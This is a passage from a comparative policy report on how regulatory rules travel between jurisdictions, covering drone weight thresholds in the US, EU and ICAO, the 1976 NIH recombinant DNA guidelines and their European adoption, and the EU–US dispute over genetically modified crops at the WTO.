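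EASA published its own plan on 18 December 2015, two days after the American rule. It had proposed dividing small drones at 1 kg and 4 kg in a consultation that July, and many respondents asked for a class of harmless drones that would be exempt from most aviation rules. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of unmanned aircraft* (2015) suggested 250 grams for this class "as a starting point". It cited the FAA task force for the figure, along with a study by la Cour-Harbo, a researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, on the mass at which a drone is harmless.

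The American number therefore influenced the European one, and EASA acknowledged this within a month of the task force's report. But EASA might have chosen 250 grams even without it, based only on the Danish study published the same year. A chart in the same EASA document still refers to toys of less than 500 grams, which suggests that EASA had only recently begun considering 250 grams.

In February 2016 EASA (2016) presented the class in Tokyo as "Harmless < 250 g", with the threshold still to be confirmed by an impact assessment. By August it had a different justification, based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries. It set the limits at 250 grams and 15 metres per second, a combination meant to make any injury improbable. At that speed a 250-gram drone carries 28 joules, about a third of the energy in the American calculation. EASA could keep the same weight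 under a stricter standard of harm because it could also set a lower speed. It most likely kept 250 grams because everyone was already discussing that figure, which would be an example of the narrowing effect.

The proposal EASA put out for comment in May 2017 exempted operators of drones lighter than 250 grams from registration, according to *EU aviation agency proposing rules for drone operation* (2017). The EU regulation that followed, 2019/947, requires operators to register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it could hit a person with more than 80 joules of energy. The American task force also used 80 joules in its calculation, and 80 is a less obvious choice than 250. European officials may have taken the figure from the task force, but they could also have read its sources, MITRE and a British study, for themselves.

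Manufacturers then designed drones to weigh less than the limit. In 2019 DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the consumer market and had a seat on the task force, launched a folding drone that weighed 249 grams. For Japan, where the law applied from 200 grams, it made a 199-gram version with a smaller battery. If a government lowers its limit now, its rules will cover many drones that buyers chose because they were exempt.

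Some governments have lowered their weight limits anyway. Japan moved to 100 grams in 2022. Britain, which had kept the European limit after leaving the EU, has required people to pass an online test before flying most drones of 100 grams or more since January 2026. The earlier limit was therefore hard to change, but not permanent. Whether the same will be true of the amount of computing that American officials provisionally chose in 2023 to identify the most powerful AI models is an open question.

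### How EU law displaced national drone rules

Until 2018, EU aviation law covered only civil drones heavier than 150 kg, so nearly every drone in Europe flew under national rules. EASA complained in 2015 that these rules differed between countries and that no state had to recognise another's permits. A Belgian surveyor who wanted to work in France needed a second authorisation.

Regulation 2018/1139 extended the EU's powers to drones of every size. Two further acts supplied the detail, and the European Commission's *Non-paper from the Commission services on the draft implementing and delegated acts* explains their purpose. One became Regulation 2019/947, which sets rules for operating drones. The other sets design requirements, mainly for consumer drones.

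The operating rules sort flights by risk. In the "open" category, a pilot needs no permission if the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within sight and keeps below a maximum height. Flights outside those limits usually fall into the "specific" category, where the operator assesses the risks and the national authority then authorises the flight. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights and has rules much like those for ordinary aviation.

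The EU drone rules took effect on 31 December 2020 and replaced national law on who needs a permit. EASA's 2016 draft would have kept existing national permits valid for up to three years, but the final rules gave most holders one year. Model aircraft clubs had until the start of 2023, and they can still fly under special terms if their national authority approves. EASA had considered exempting model aircraft because the clubs had a good safety record, but it could not find a definition that separated a model aircraft from a drone. Without one, anyone could have avoided the rules by calling their drone a model.

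Germany's national regime was only three years old when the EU rules replaced it. Its ordinance of April 2017 required a name plate on drones above 250 grams, proof of knowledge above 2 kg and an official permit above 5 kg. The EU categories replaced the permit and the proof of knowledge. Most restrictions on where drones may fly survived, because the EU regulation lets each state designate zones that restrict or prohibit them. In 2021 the Bundestag turned many of the old prohibitions, including those for residential property, motorways and nature reserves, into such zones, so German law still governs flights over these places.

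By 2017, it was hard to trace influence between national and European drone rules, as the German name-plate requirement shows. EASA had published the 250-gram figure in a document partly intended to guide states that were about to write or change their own rules. Germany's ordinance used the same figure sixteen months later. The EU regulation came after the ordinance, but that order alone does not show that the EU took the figure from Germany.

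France had regulated drones since 2012, mainly through a handful of standard scenarios. An operator whose flight fitted a scenario could follow conditions the authorities had worked out in advance. EU law also has standard scenarios, which EASA introduced so that operators and authorities would not have to repeat the same risk assessment. EASA did not mention France, so it may have reached the same sensible idea independently. French operators could keep using the national scenarios until the end of 2025, five years after the EU rules took effect. France also still requires owners to register each drone of 800 grams or more. In these categories, EU law requires registration of the operator but not of each aircraft, so the French requirement fills a gap.

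EU law sets the upper limit of the open category at 25 kg, a figure EASA acknowledged taking from national rules. EASA proposed it because many member states already used it, as did the United States, Canada and Brazil. The common system replaced European states' separate permit systems, but its lowest and highest weight limits were ones that regulators had already chosen elsewhere.

### The international rules

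The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has produced two sets of rules for drones, with very different force. Its model regulations are a voluntary template, which ICAO wrote because member states asked for help with drones that do not fly internationally under instrument flight rules. They have three parts, numbered 101, 102 and 149. Under Part 101, a drone of 25 kg or less can fly in standard conditions without further review, though one heavier than 15 kg needs an inspection. All drones should be registered, without the 250-gram exemption.

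ICAO credits the model to the regulations of "many States" without singling one out. New Zealand is the obvious candidate. Its rules for drones are in Parts 101 and 102, its Part 149 covers organisations that oversee recreational flying, and it also requires approval for drones between 15 and 25 kg. There is no aviation reason to put certified drone operations in a part numbered 102, so the match with the model makes copying likely even without a drafting record. Canada's contribution is documented, because ICAO reproduces a Canadian advisory circular on safety assurance in its guidance and labels it as Canadian.

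If New Zealand's rules are the source of the model, they have spread widely for a small country's rules. But any government that uses the model is copying New Zealand by choice.

The second set, Annex 6 Part IV, is more binding because it contains international standards for remotely piloted aircraft, and countries must notify ICAO if their own rules differ. The ICAO Council adopted it in March 2024, and it has applied since 26 November 2026. It requires operators to hold a certificate similar to an airline's. When ICAO announced the standards, it explained that this certificate was the last of the three main requirements for international flights, after a remote pilot licence and a certificate of airworthiness.

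ICAO's *Annex 6* (2024) hardly applies to small drones, because it covers aircraft that hold an airworthiness certificate under another annex and whose operators fly internationally. The foreword, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) reproduces, excludes flights in the open and specific categories. If a drone in one of those categories crosses a border, the national regulations of each state apply. ICAO encourages governments to use the standards for domestic flights too, but does not require it. National rules for small drones remain in place because the treaty standards do not cover them.

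The foreword draws partly on European work. It advises states to sort drone flights into "open", "specific" and "certified" categories and describes each in much the same terms as EASA did in 2015. Those labels are distinctive, the European text came first, and EASA took part in the ICAO panel that wrote the standards. EASA also worked with a wider group of aviation authorities that may have shaped both texts. Even so, the evidence for this link is better than for any link between Germany's driverless-vehicle ordinance and the UN rules. However, ICAO took the categories from a European draft, and the foreword is explanatory material that is not binding.

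A small regulator may adopt an international standard by copying its text. ICAO invites states to use its exact wording in their own law, and Fiji copied it so closely that the foreword to its version still has the placeholder "[date]" where the date the Council adopted the requirements should be.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The ICAO standards do not cover domestic flights, so the United States can write its own rule for the most commercially important ones, in which the drone flies out of the pilot's sight. Deliveries and pipeline inspections depend on such flights. Under Part 107, most commercial operators still need an individual waiver for them, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Without a waiver, the pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight.

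In August 2025, the FAA published a proposed rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. It would add to Part 107 rather than replace it. The most disputed provision would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, which reverses the usual order. The proposal makes exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. In the large area that remains, pilots of old aeroplanes without transmitters would have to look out for drones the size of a suitcase.

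The FAA missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that an executive order had set for the final Part 108 rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay more to the dispute over right of way than to bureaucratic slowness. The agency had reopened the comment period in January to hear more on that question. It sent the final text to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The text was still there on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the FAA publishes the rule, most American companies that want to fly a drone out of sight must ask for permission case by case, much as they did under section 333 to fly one at all.

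## Recombinant DNA research: the 1976 American guidelines and their copies abroad

The researchers who invented genetic engineering asked for rules themselves, years before anyone sold a product made with it, whereas American regulators dealt with small drones when shops were already selling them by the million.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it each time it divides, so one successful experiment can yield billions of cells that carry, for example, genes from a monkey virus.

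### From a letter to federal guidelines

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. In July 1974 he and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

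The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States. The participants agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with suitable containment, though some experiments should still wait. The NIH committee wrote three drafts of detailed rules based on this agreement, finishing in December 1975. The new NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then dismayed the committee's members by insisting on a public hearing.

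Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter, as NIH (1976) announced that day. They had no expiry date, but they called for a review at least once a year and banned certain experiments only for the time being. They were therefore an interim rule with a review clause, like Germany's driverless-vehicle ordinance.

### How the guidelines worked

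*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment, one of the two kinds of barrier the guidelines combined. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs.

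The other barrier was the host organism. Most researchers used K12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel. Ordinary K12 systems counted as EK1. EK2 required that the inserted DNA survive in no more than one in 100 million cells outside special laboratory conditions. To achieve this, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA that carried the foreign genes, for example by making the bacterium depend on special nutrients. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but no EK3 systems.

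Every permitted experiment with K12 needed a P level and an EK level, which depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. Plant DNA usually needed only P2 and EK1, while primate DNA needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3, because primate genes might work in people and primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people. A researcher who first purified one harmless fragment to 99 per cent could go down one step on either scale.

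The guidelines prohibited researchers from using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, inserting genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or making plant diseases more virulent. Researchers also could not spread drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, if that might make a treatment less effective, or release any modified organisms into the environment. The guidelines limited cultures to 10 litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product.

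The lead researcher had to assess the hazard and train the staff. Each institution set up a biohazard committee to certify its laboratories, but NIH's grant reviewers checked the hazard assessment. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that American scientists preferred this arrangement because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. The scientists later complained about how long NIH took to approve changes.

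The sanction for violating the guidelines was the loss of a grant. At first they bound only research that NIH supported, but the other federal agencies involved then agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, although NIH hoped they would comply.

### Adenovirus DNA in a bacterium

In 1976, a biologist could study the genes of adenoviruses, which cause colds and other illnesses, by inserting pieces of their DNA into the K12 strain of E. coli and letting the bacteria multiply them. The guidelines required either P4 physical containment with EK2 biological containment, or P3 with EK3. Since no EK3 system existed, only the few laboratories with a P4 facility could do the work. After isolating a clone and showing that it contained no harmful viral genes, the biologist could move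 down to P3.

In France, the national control commission allowed an adenovirus experiment of this kind at P3 containment. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, also approved it. In December 1977 EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing that the American requirements for viral DNA were too strict. The *New York Times* reported that European laboratories were already doing studies that Americans could not.

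A month later, NIH and EMBO brought virologists together at Ascot in England. The virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and in most cases less risky. NIH accepted nearly all their recommendations in the revised guidelines, which took effect on 2 January 1979 and lowered the containment required for most viral DNA.

Most of the experimental support came afterwards. In 1979 an EMBO-sponsored team published tests in which it had inserted DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacterial DNA. None of the combinations infected mouse cells as readily as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less infective. The result supported the virologists' general argument, although polyoma is not an adenovirus.

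### European copies and the British alternative

EMBO's advisory committee recommended the NIH guidelines for most of Western Europe in February 1976, four months before NIH issued them. Its members reasoned that the American risk estimates were largely conjecture and that European estimates would be no better. Several smaller countries were waiting for such advice. NIH also sent the text to foreign embassies and briefed EMBO officials and the World Health Organization in person.

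The American guidelines are a clear case of a national rule copied abroad, but European scientists also influenced their drafting. Tooze and the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner attended the NIH committee's drafting meetings. Another EMBO scientist, Charles Weissmann, wrote to NIH in February 1976 that the evidence did not justify tightening the guidelines further. The journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence at the time as a kind of "veto power".

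Britain developed its own system. According to Huzair in *Risk and regulatory culture*, British officials began discussing the subject in 1970, three years before their American counterparts. A government committee reported in January 1975, before Asilomar, and a second one proposed a permanent system in 1976. This system included a new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which judged experiments case by case, with none forbidden in advance. The group included representatives of laboratory staff and the public as well as scientists. Singer found the British definitions somewhat stricter than the American ones at the lower containment levels but apparently looser at the top.

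Fredrickson compared the American guidelines to a code and the British system to common law. A case-by-case system adapts better to experiments nobody foresaw but needs a standing group of experts to run it. A small country could copy the American tables much more easily than assemble a British-style advisory group.

After the British report, EMBO let each country choose between the American and British models, while the European Science Foundation, an association of research councils and academies, recommended the British one. France drafted its own rules. When NIH relaxed its guidelines, EMBO endorsed the new version and urged European governments to follow it, arguing that stricter rules would put their biologists "at a disadvantage". France and Switzerland loosened their rules in line with the American revision. EMBO also advised other countries against a new British method for calculating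 risk, even though Brenner had devised it.

### What reached the OECD and the European Community

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took up the subject as genetic engineering moved into industry. Its legally non-binding *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations* (1986) says that the vast majority of large-scale industrial uses will involve low-risk organisms, which need only "good industrial large-scale practice", and that riskier organisms need physical or biological containment that matches the risk.

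The OECD did not adopt the P and EK levels, but it kept the principle behind them, that containment should match the estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* traces this principle to Asilomar. Scientists who had worked under the NIH guidelines or copies of them would have known it well and probably carried it over, though any safety engineer might have proposed the same thing. The OECD may also have influenced the NIH. A later version of the NIH guidelines, in *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels*, has a category called "Good Large Scale Practice", which is the OECD's phrase without the word "industrial".

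The OECD recommendation says that there is "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms. All twelve members of the European Community belonged to the OECD, but in April 1990 they adopted two directives specifically on these organisms, one covering work in laboratories and factories and the other covering the release of modified organisms, including crops.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms. It put those that met its safety criteria in Group I and all others in Group II. It also separated small-scale research and teaching from everything else. Anyone using a laboratory or factory for such work for the first time had to notify the national authority, and for Group II had to wait for its consent. After that, the duties depended on the work:

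| | Small-scale research or teaching | Industrial or large-scale work |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | Keep records | Notify the authority and start after 60 days unless it objects |
| Group II | Notify the authority and start after 60 days unless it objects | Wait for the authority's consent |

The directive gives "10 litres culture volume or less" as its example of small scale, the same volume as in the NIH guidelines. Ten litres is a common size for a laboratory fermenter, so the match is weak evidence that the guidelines influenced the directive.

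The law's definition of its scope is better evidence. The NIH guidelines applied to a technique, the joining of DNA outside a living cell, whether or not the result was dangerous. The 1990 directive also defines a modified micro-organism by how it was made. Its annex lists recombinant DNA techniques "as previously covered by" a 1982 Community recommendation, which had asked member states to have researchers notify such work. This documents the link between the recommendation and the directive. The NIH guidelines probably influenced the recommendation, given how many European countries were following them, but there is no similar citation to confirm it. In 1988 EMBO asked for rules based on the organism's properties instead of the technique, but legislators ignored the request.

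Much of the directive's content was familiar, but it was legally binding, while the rules it replaced had often been voluntary. Member states had until October 1991 to write it into national law. The American guidelines stayed in place because no international text obliged the United States to change them.

### Why the rules could loosen so quickly

The promise of yearly review did not help much at first. Fredrickson admits that NIH had provided no procedure for revision. He writes that the guidelines clearly needed changes within six months but remained practically frozen for two and a half years. The 1979 version set out an orderly way to amend the rules and even to abolish them.

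New evidence and new advisers did more to loosen the guidelines. The molecular biologists who drafted the 1976 text had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the K12 strain of E. coli was to cause an epidemic. NIH heard from such experts at a workshop in June 1977 and again at a meeting in Ascot. The 1979 revision exempted many experiments from the guidelines.

NIH also had no statute to amend, since none of the twelve bills on DNA research introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978 became law. Even so, the revision took two years, and NIH had to defend itself against two lawsuits, prepare an environmental impact statement and attend a second round of hearings at its parent department. By comparison, the European Commission proposed amending the 1990 directive in December 1995, and the change became law in October 1998. According to the European Commission (2001), the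 amendment introduced four risk classes and tied the paperwork to risk. The guidelines were therefore easier to change than a directive, but not by as much as their informal status might suggest.

There was little private research in 1976, so few companies had invested in complying with the strict rules or stood to gain if those rules kept competitors out. But some public laboratories had made such investments. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg finished a containment building in November 1977, at a planned cost of about 5 million German marks. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use it at P4, but it had soon become crowded with researchers working at lower containment levels. The investment could have given the laboratory a reason to defend strict rules, but it kept its value after the rules changed, so it did not produce lock-in.

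Perhaps the most important reason is that the scientists bound by the rules were also the main experts on the risk, and they wanted the rules relaxed. Competition between countries strengthened their case, because when one country relaxed its rules, scientists elsewhere could argue that theirs should be relaxed too.

### The risks scientists chose to consider

The main criticism of the guidelines also stems from that dual role. The scientists considered whether a modified organism might escape and make people ill, but not whether armies might use the technique, who would profit from it or whether anyone should alter human genes. The organisers of Asilomar had kept weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Even Tooze, who campaigned for looser rules, thought it "open to debate" whether technical experts should make policy at all.

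One reply is that the scientists could answer a narrow question. Weapons also had their own agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union secretly violated it, but guidelines enforced by withholding American grants would not have stopped a Soviet weapons programme.

The social questions are harder to dismiss. NIH did consult outsiders on the 1976 draft, including advisers on law, ethics and the environment, and in 1978 the government added more non-scientists to the advisory committee. But these people mostly commented on containment rules that scientists had drafted, and the Ascot organisers did not officially invite the British advisory group, which had lay members. A broader group would have been more likely to ask what the research was for, though it might not have been more lenient or more strict about K12.

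The drafters knew too little about infectious disease, and by Fredrickson's account this led them to overestimate the danger, so the group's narrow membership did not at first make the rules too weak.

### The replacement NIH proposed in 2026

NIH has kept revising the guidelines. In September 2024 it added requirements for research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would (NIH, 2024). Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

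In September 2025 NIH began work on a replacement for the guidelines. It published a draft in *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The new policy would cover laboratory research with any biohazard that may threaten human health, including unmodified natural pathogens and toxins. This would end the guidelines' focus on technique, which dates from 1976. NIH also wants to reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

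Enforcement would still depend on NIH funding, but the rules would cover more research. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the current guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at an institution that receives NIH money for such research. The draft policy would cover all biohazard research at an institution that receives any NIH money. Local committees would remain, with at least two members from outside the institution. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. NIH suggests that the policy "may serve globally as a model framework", and invites institutions it does not fund to follow it voluntarily.

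## Genetically modified crops: two national systems and a trade dispute

The 1976 laboratory guidelines banned the release of modified organisms into the environment. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant modified crops in open fields, and governments needed rules for that. The United States and the European Community started from opposite principles, and each later found an international agreement that suited it. Neither called its system provisional, but European governments later took provisional measures that banned or held up particular crops, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel had to decide whether the measures' provisional status was a defence.

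### Products in Washington, techniques in Brussels

In 1986 the American government published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws instead of asking Congress for a new one. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) deals with risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides, including those a plant makes in its own tissue, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food and feed. Under the framework's central principle, agencies regulate a product for its characteristics and risks, regardless of the process its developer used, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

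USDA never quite followed this principle of reviewing the product, and whether it reviewed a crop often depended on how the developer had made it. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had power over plant pests, which are organisms that can injure plants. This power did not clearly cover crops such as maize, so APHIS regulated any engineered organism that contains genetic material from a plant pest, along with any other that it considers a likely pest. Most early modified crops met this test because their developers had used DNA from a plant virus or bacterium to insert the new gene or switch it on. A crop made without such DNA could avoid review even if its new trait was the same.

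The European Community's Directive 90/220, the companion to the 1990 directive on contained use, required consent before anyone released or sold an organism altered by certain techniques. A company applied in one member state, and a consent covered the whole Community. If another state objected, the Commission consulted its scientific committees and put a decision to a vote of the member states.

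The directive also had a safeguard clause, which let a state provisionally restrict or ban an approved product on its own territory if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. The Community would then decide whether the restriction or ban should remain. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 text but kept the consent procedure and a safeguard clause.

### One maize in both systems

Monsanto's MON 810 maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and so makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. In the United States, APHIS considered whether the maize was a plant pest, the EPA assessed the protein as a pesticide, and the FDA discussed food safety with Monsanto in a consultation that was formally voluntary. All three agencies had finished by the end of 1996.

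Once APHIS concludes that a crop is not a plant pest, it must grant the crop "nonregulated status" and can no longer regulate it. APHIS still works this way. In March 2026 it deregulated another insect-resistant maize, Bayer's MON 95275, after finding the crop unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than unmodified maize (*USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance*, 2026).

The European Commission approved MON 810 in April 1998, but Austria banned it in June 1999. Austria used the safeguard clause against MON 810 and two other approved kinds of maize, according to Just Food's *Austria, Greece may face legal challenges against GM bans*. The other two were Bt176, which also makes a Bt protein, and T25, which tolerates a weedkiller.

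Monsanto's approval for MON 810 was valid across the Community, but any one government could suspend it at home. Austria based its ban on laboratory studies. In one, researchers had fed monarch butterfly caterpillars pollen from a different Bt maize. In two others, researchers had tested the effects of the Bt toxin on lacewings, which eat crop pests.

### Two agreements with different demands

The WTO's 1994 Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers measures against risks to human, animal or plant health from pests, diseases and contaminated food. Article 2.2 forbids members to maintain such measures without sufficient scientific evidence, and Article 5.1 requires them to base the measures on a risk assessment. A government may aim for a very high level of safety, but it must first identify a risk.

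This suited the American approach, in which agencies treat a modified crop much like an ordinary one unless they find a relevant difference. But negotiators had in mind the dispute over Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, and they finished the agreement before there was any real trade in modified crops, so the United States had not carried the 1986 framework into it.

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on modified organisms, in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Before the first shipment of a product such as modified seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country and obtain its consent. The importer generally has 270 days to decide and can ask for more information. It may also act as a precaution, because under Article 10(6) a lack of scientific certainty about possible harm to biodiversity "shall not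 prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or reduce the harm. Grain for food, feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade, follows a lighter procedure that does not require individual consent.

The Protocol, like European law, requires consent before release and covers organisms that result from modern biotechnology. But many developing countries had no biosafety law of their own and wanted advance consent at least as much as the Europeans did, so the Protocol might well have included this requirement without the 1990 directive. European influence is more plausible in the wording on precaution, which the EU pressed hard for in the final talks.

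Most of the main exporters did not join the Protocol, although Brazil did. By 2006 the United States had not signed it, and Argentina and Canada had signed but not ratified it, according to the WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2006). Australia, Chile and Uruguay were not parties either.

The negotiators also had not settled which agreement should prevail in a conflict. They wrote in the preamble that the Protocol did not change rights under existing agreements, and in the next clause that they did not intend to subordinate it to those agreements.

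### The complaints

In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block new approvals until the Community had stricter rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Approvals stopped, although nobody formally adopted a moratorium. The halt was intended as an interim measure, but it had no official text or end date.

The United States and Canada complained to the WTO on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States said in its first submission that the European moratorium had also contributed to restrictions on trade and research in some developing countries. If that is right, other countries copied the moratorium, but the evidence comes from a litigant with a reason to emphasise the damage.

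The complainants challenged the moratorium itself, the delays to 27 individual products and the national safeguard bans. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed the nine bans, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, an article from the Global Farmer Network, a farmers' group that welcomed the ruling. The parties filed more than 3,100 documents. The panel reported on 29 September 2006, more than two and a half years after the WTO appointed its members.

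### What the panel decided

The Community denied that there had been a moratorium. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, by the US trade representative's office, the panel found that there had been one from June 1999 until August 2003, the month the WTO set up the panel. It also found that the moratorium and the handling of 24 of the 27 products broke the SPS Agreement's requirement to complete approval procedures without undue delay.

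The complainants lost their other arguments against the moratorium. They had said that it lacked a risk assessment and sufficient evidence, but the panel treated it as a decision about procedure. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the panel reasoned that delaying final decisions did not itself set a level of health protection, so the moratorium was not an "SPS measure" that needed a scientific basis. Europe's defeat was narrow, but it matters to any government that wants to wait, because a government that requires approval before sale can't stop deciding applications for years while it writes a better law.

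The panel ruled against the safeguard bans on scientific grounds. The governments had not based the bans on risk assessments, so the panel presumed that the bans also lacked sufficient scientific evidence. Austria's documents mentioned possible harms without estimating how likely they were. The researchers who had fed modified maize to the lacewings' prey had declined to draw conclusions about what would happen in a field.

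*From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, points out that the panel did not examine whether modified crops are safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones in trade law, or whether the Community may require approval before sale. The panel rejected Argentina's claim of discrimination because Argentina had not shown that European rules treated imports worse for being foreign.

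### Why the Protocol did not help Europe

The Community asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in the light of the Cartagena Protocol. It relied on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to take account of other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties".

The panel read "the parties" as all parties to the treaty being interpreted, here every WTO member. None of the three complainants was a party to the Protocol, so the panel did not have to take it into account. The panel added that a state was unlikely to agree to have its treaty obligations reinterpreted through rules it had chosen not to accept. The Protocol had in any case entered into force thirteen days after the WTO established the panel.

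That last argument is a strong one against using the Protocol to bind the United States, but the panel's reading was broader than necessary. The WTO had about 150 members, and hardly any later treaty includes them all, so one member's absence could remove the duty to consider a treaty. The panel left open what it would do if every government in a dispute were a party to the other treaty and wanted it considered. It also accepted that a panel may consult an outside treaty as evidence of what a word means, much as it would consult a dictionary. It studied the provisions the Community had cited but did not find it necessary or appropriate to rely on them.

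The Community also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The United States replied that precaution had no single agreed formulation and was an "approach", not a principle. The panel declined to rule on the question because it could resolve the case without doing so. Europe had helped to write precaution into a treaty but could not rely on it in disputes with the exporters most likely to bring them.

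### When "provisional" is a defence

The SPS Agreement has its own allowance for interim rules, in Article 5.7. A government that satisfies this article does not need a risk assessment. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, sets out the four conditions that the WTO's Appellate Body had drawn from the text in an earlier case:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
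2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure has to meet all the conditions. Evidence counts as insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, so doubt about the assessment's conclusion is not enough.

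The European bans failed because the panel inferred that there had been enough evidence for a risk assessment. It drew this inference from the work of the Community's scientific committee, which had assessed the crops before approval and confirmed its assessments after the bans. For example, Austria banned T25 in April 2000, and in November the committee concluded that Austria's information did not change its assessment. To defend the bans, the Community's lawyers had to cast doubt on the Community's own scientific advice.

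The Austrian bans failed on the evidence, which was enough to decide the point. Their record on the other conditions was mixed. Austria cited published experiments, so it could fairly claim to have acted on pertinent information. Its case on later research looks weaker. The Community submitted a 2003 Austrian study on toxicity and allergy, but the panel found that it evaluated methods of risk assessment rather than the effects of any particular food. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the Austrian and Greek cases at the Commission's request and found no new evidence of risk, but the bans continued. In June 2005 the member states' ministers voted down the Commission's proposals to end the national bans. The nominally provisional ban on MON 810 had been in place for seven years when the panel reported.

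Japan had used the word "provisional" even more loosely in the case that produced the four conditions. It required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain imported fruits, even after the exporter had shown that the treatment worked on another variety. Japan argued that this rule, then 48 years old, was a provisional measure if the evidence for it was insufficient. Japan lost because it had neither sought the missing information nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time.

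Lang thinks that governments should not lose the right to a provisional measure merely because they neglect the research. If Article 5.7 stopped applying while the evidence was still insufficient, a government would have to base its measure on a risk assessment that nobody could yet make. He would treat the neglect as a separate breach and leave the measure in force. In the Japanese case, the United States had objected that such a reading would let members keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang answers that they would still have to prove that the evidence was insufficient. But a government can help to keep the evidence insufficient by doing no research, so the American objection seems stronger, even though Lang is right about the problem with requiring a risk assessment.

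Lang's criticism of the panel's treatment of Greece is more persuasive. Greece had banned Topas 19/2, an oilseed rape that tolerates a weedkiller. It said that Greeks gather and eat wild relatives of the plant, that the new gene might spread to these, and that the original assessment had not considered the consequences. The panel relied on the scientific committee's reply that Greece's information would not change its assessment. As he points out, this reply did not show that the committee had assessed that particular risk or had enough evidence to do so.

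In October 2008, the Appellate Body gave governments more latitude in another dispute. It said they may take provisional measures when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether existing knowledge still permits a sufficiently objective assessment of risk. An earlier risk assessment therefore does not necessarily prevent a government from relying on Article 5.7. Austria would have had a better case under this test, but it would still have had to explain why the scientific committee was wrong about the same studies.

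### What changed after the ruling

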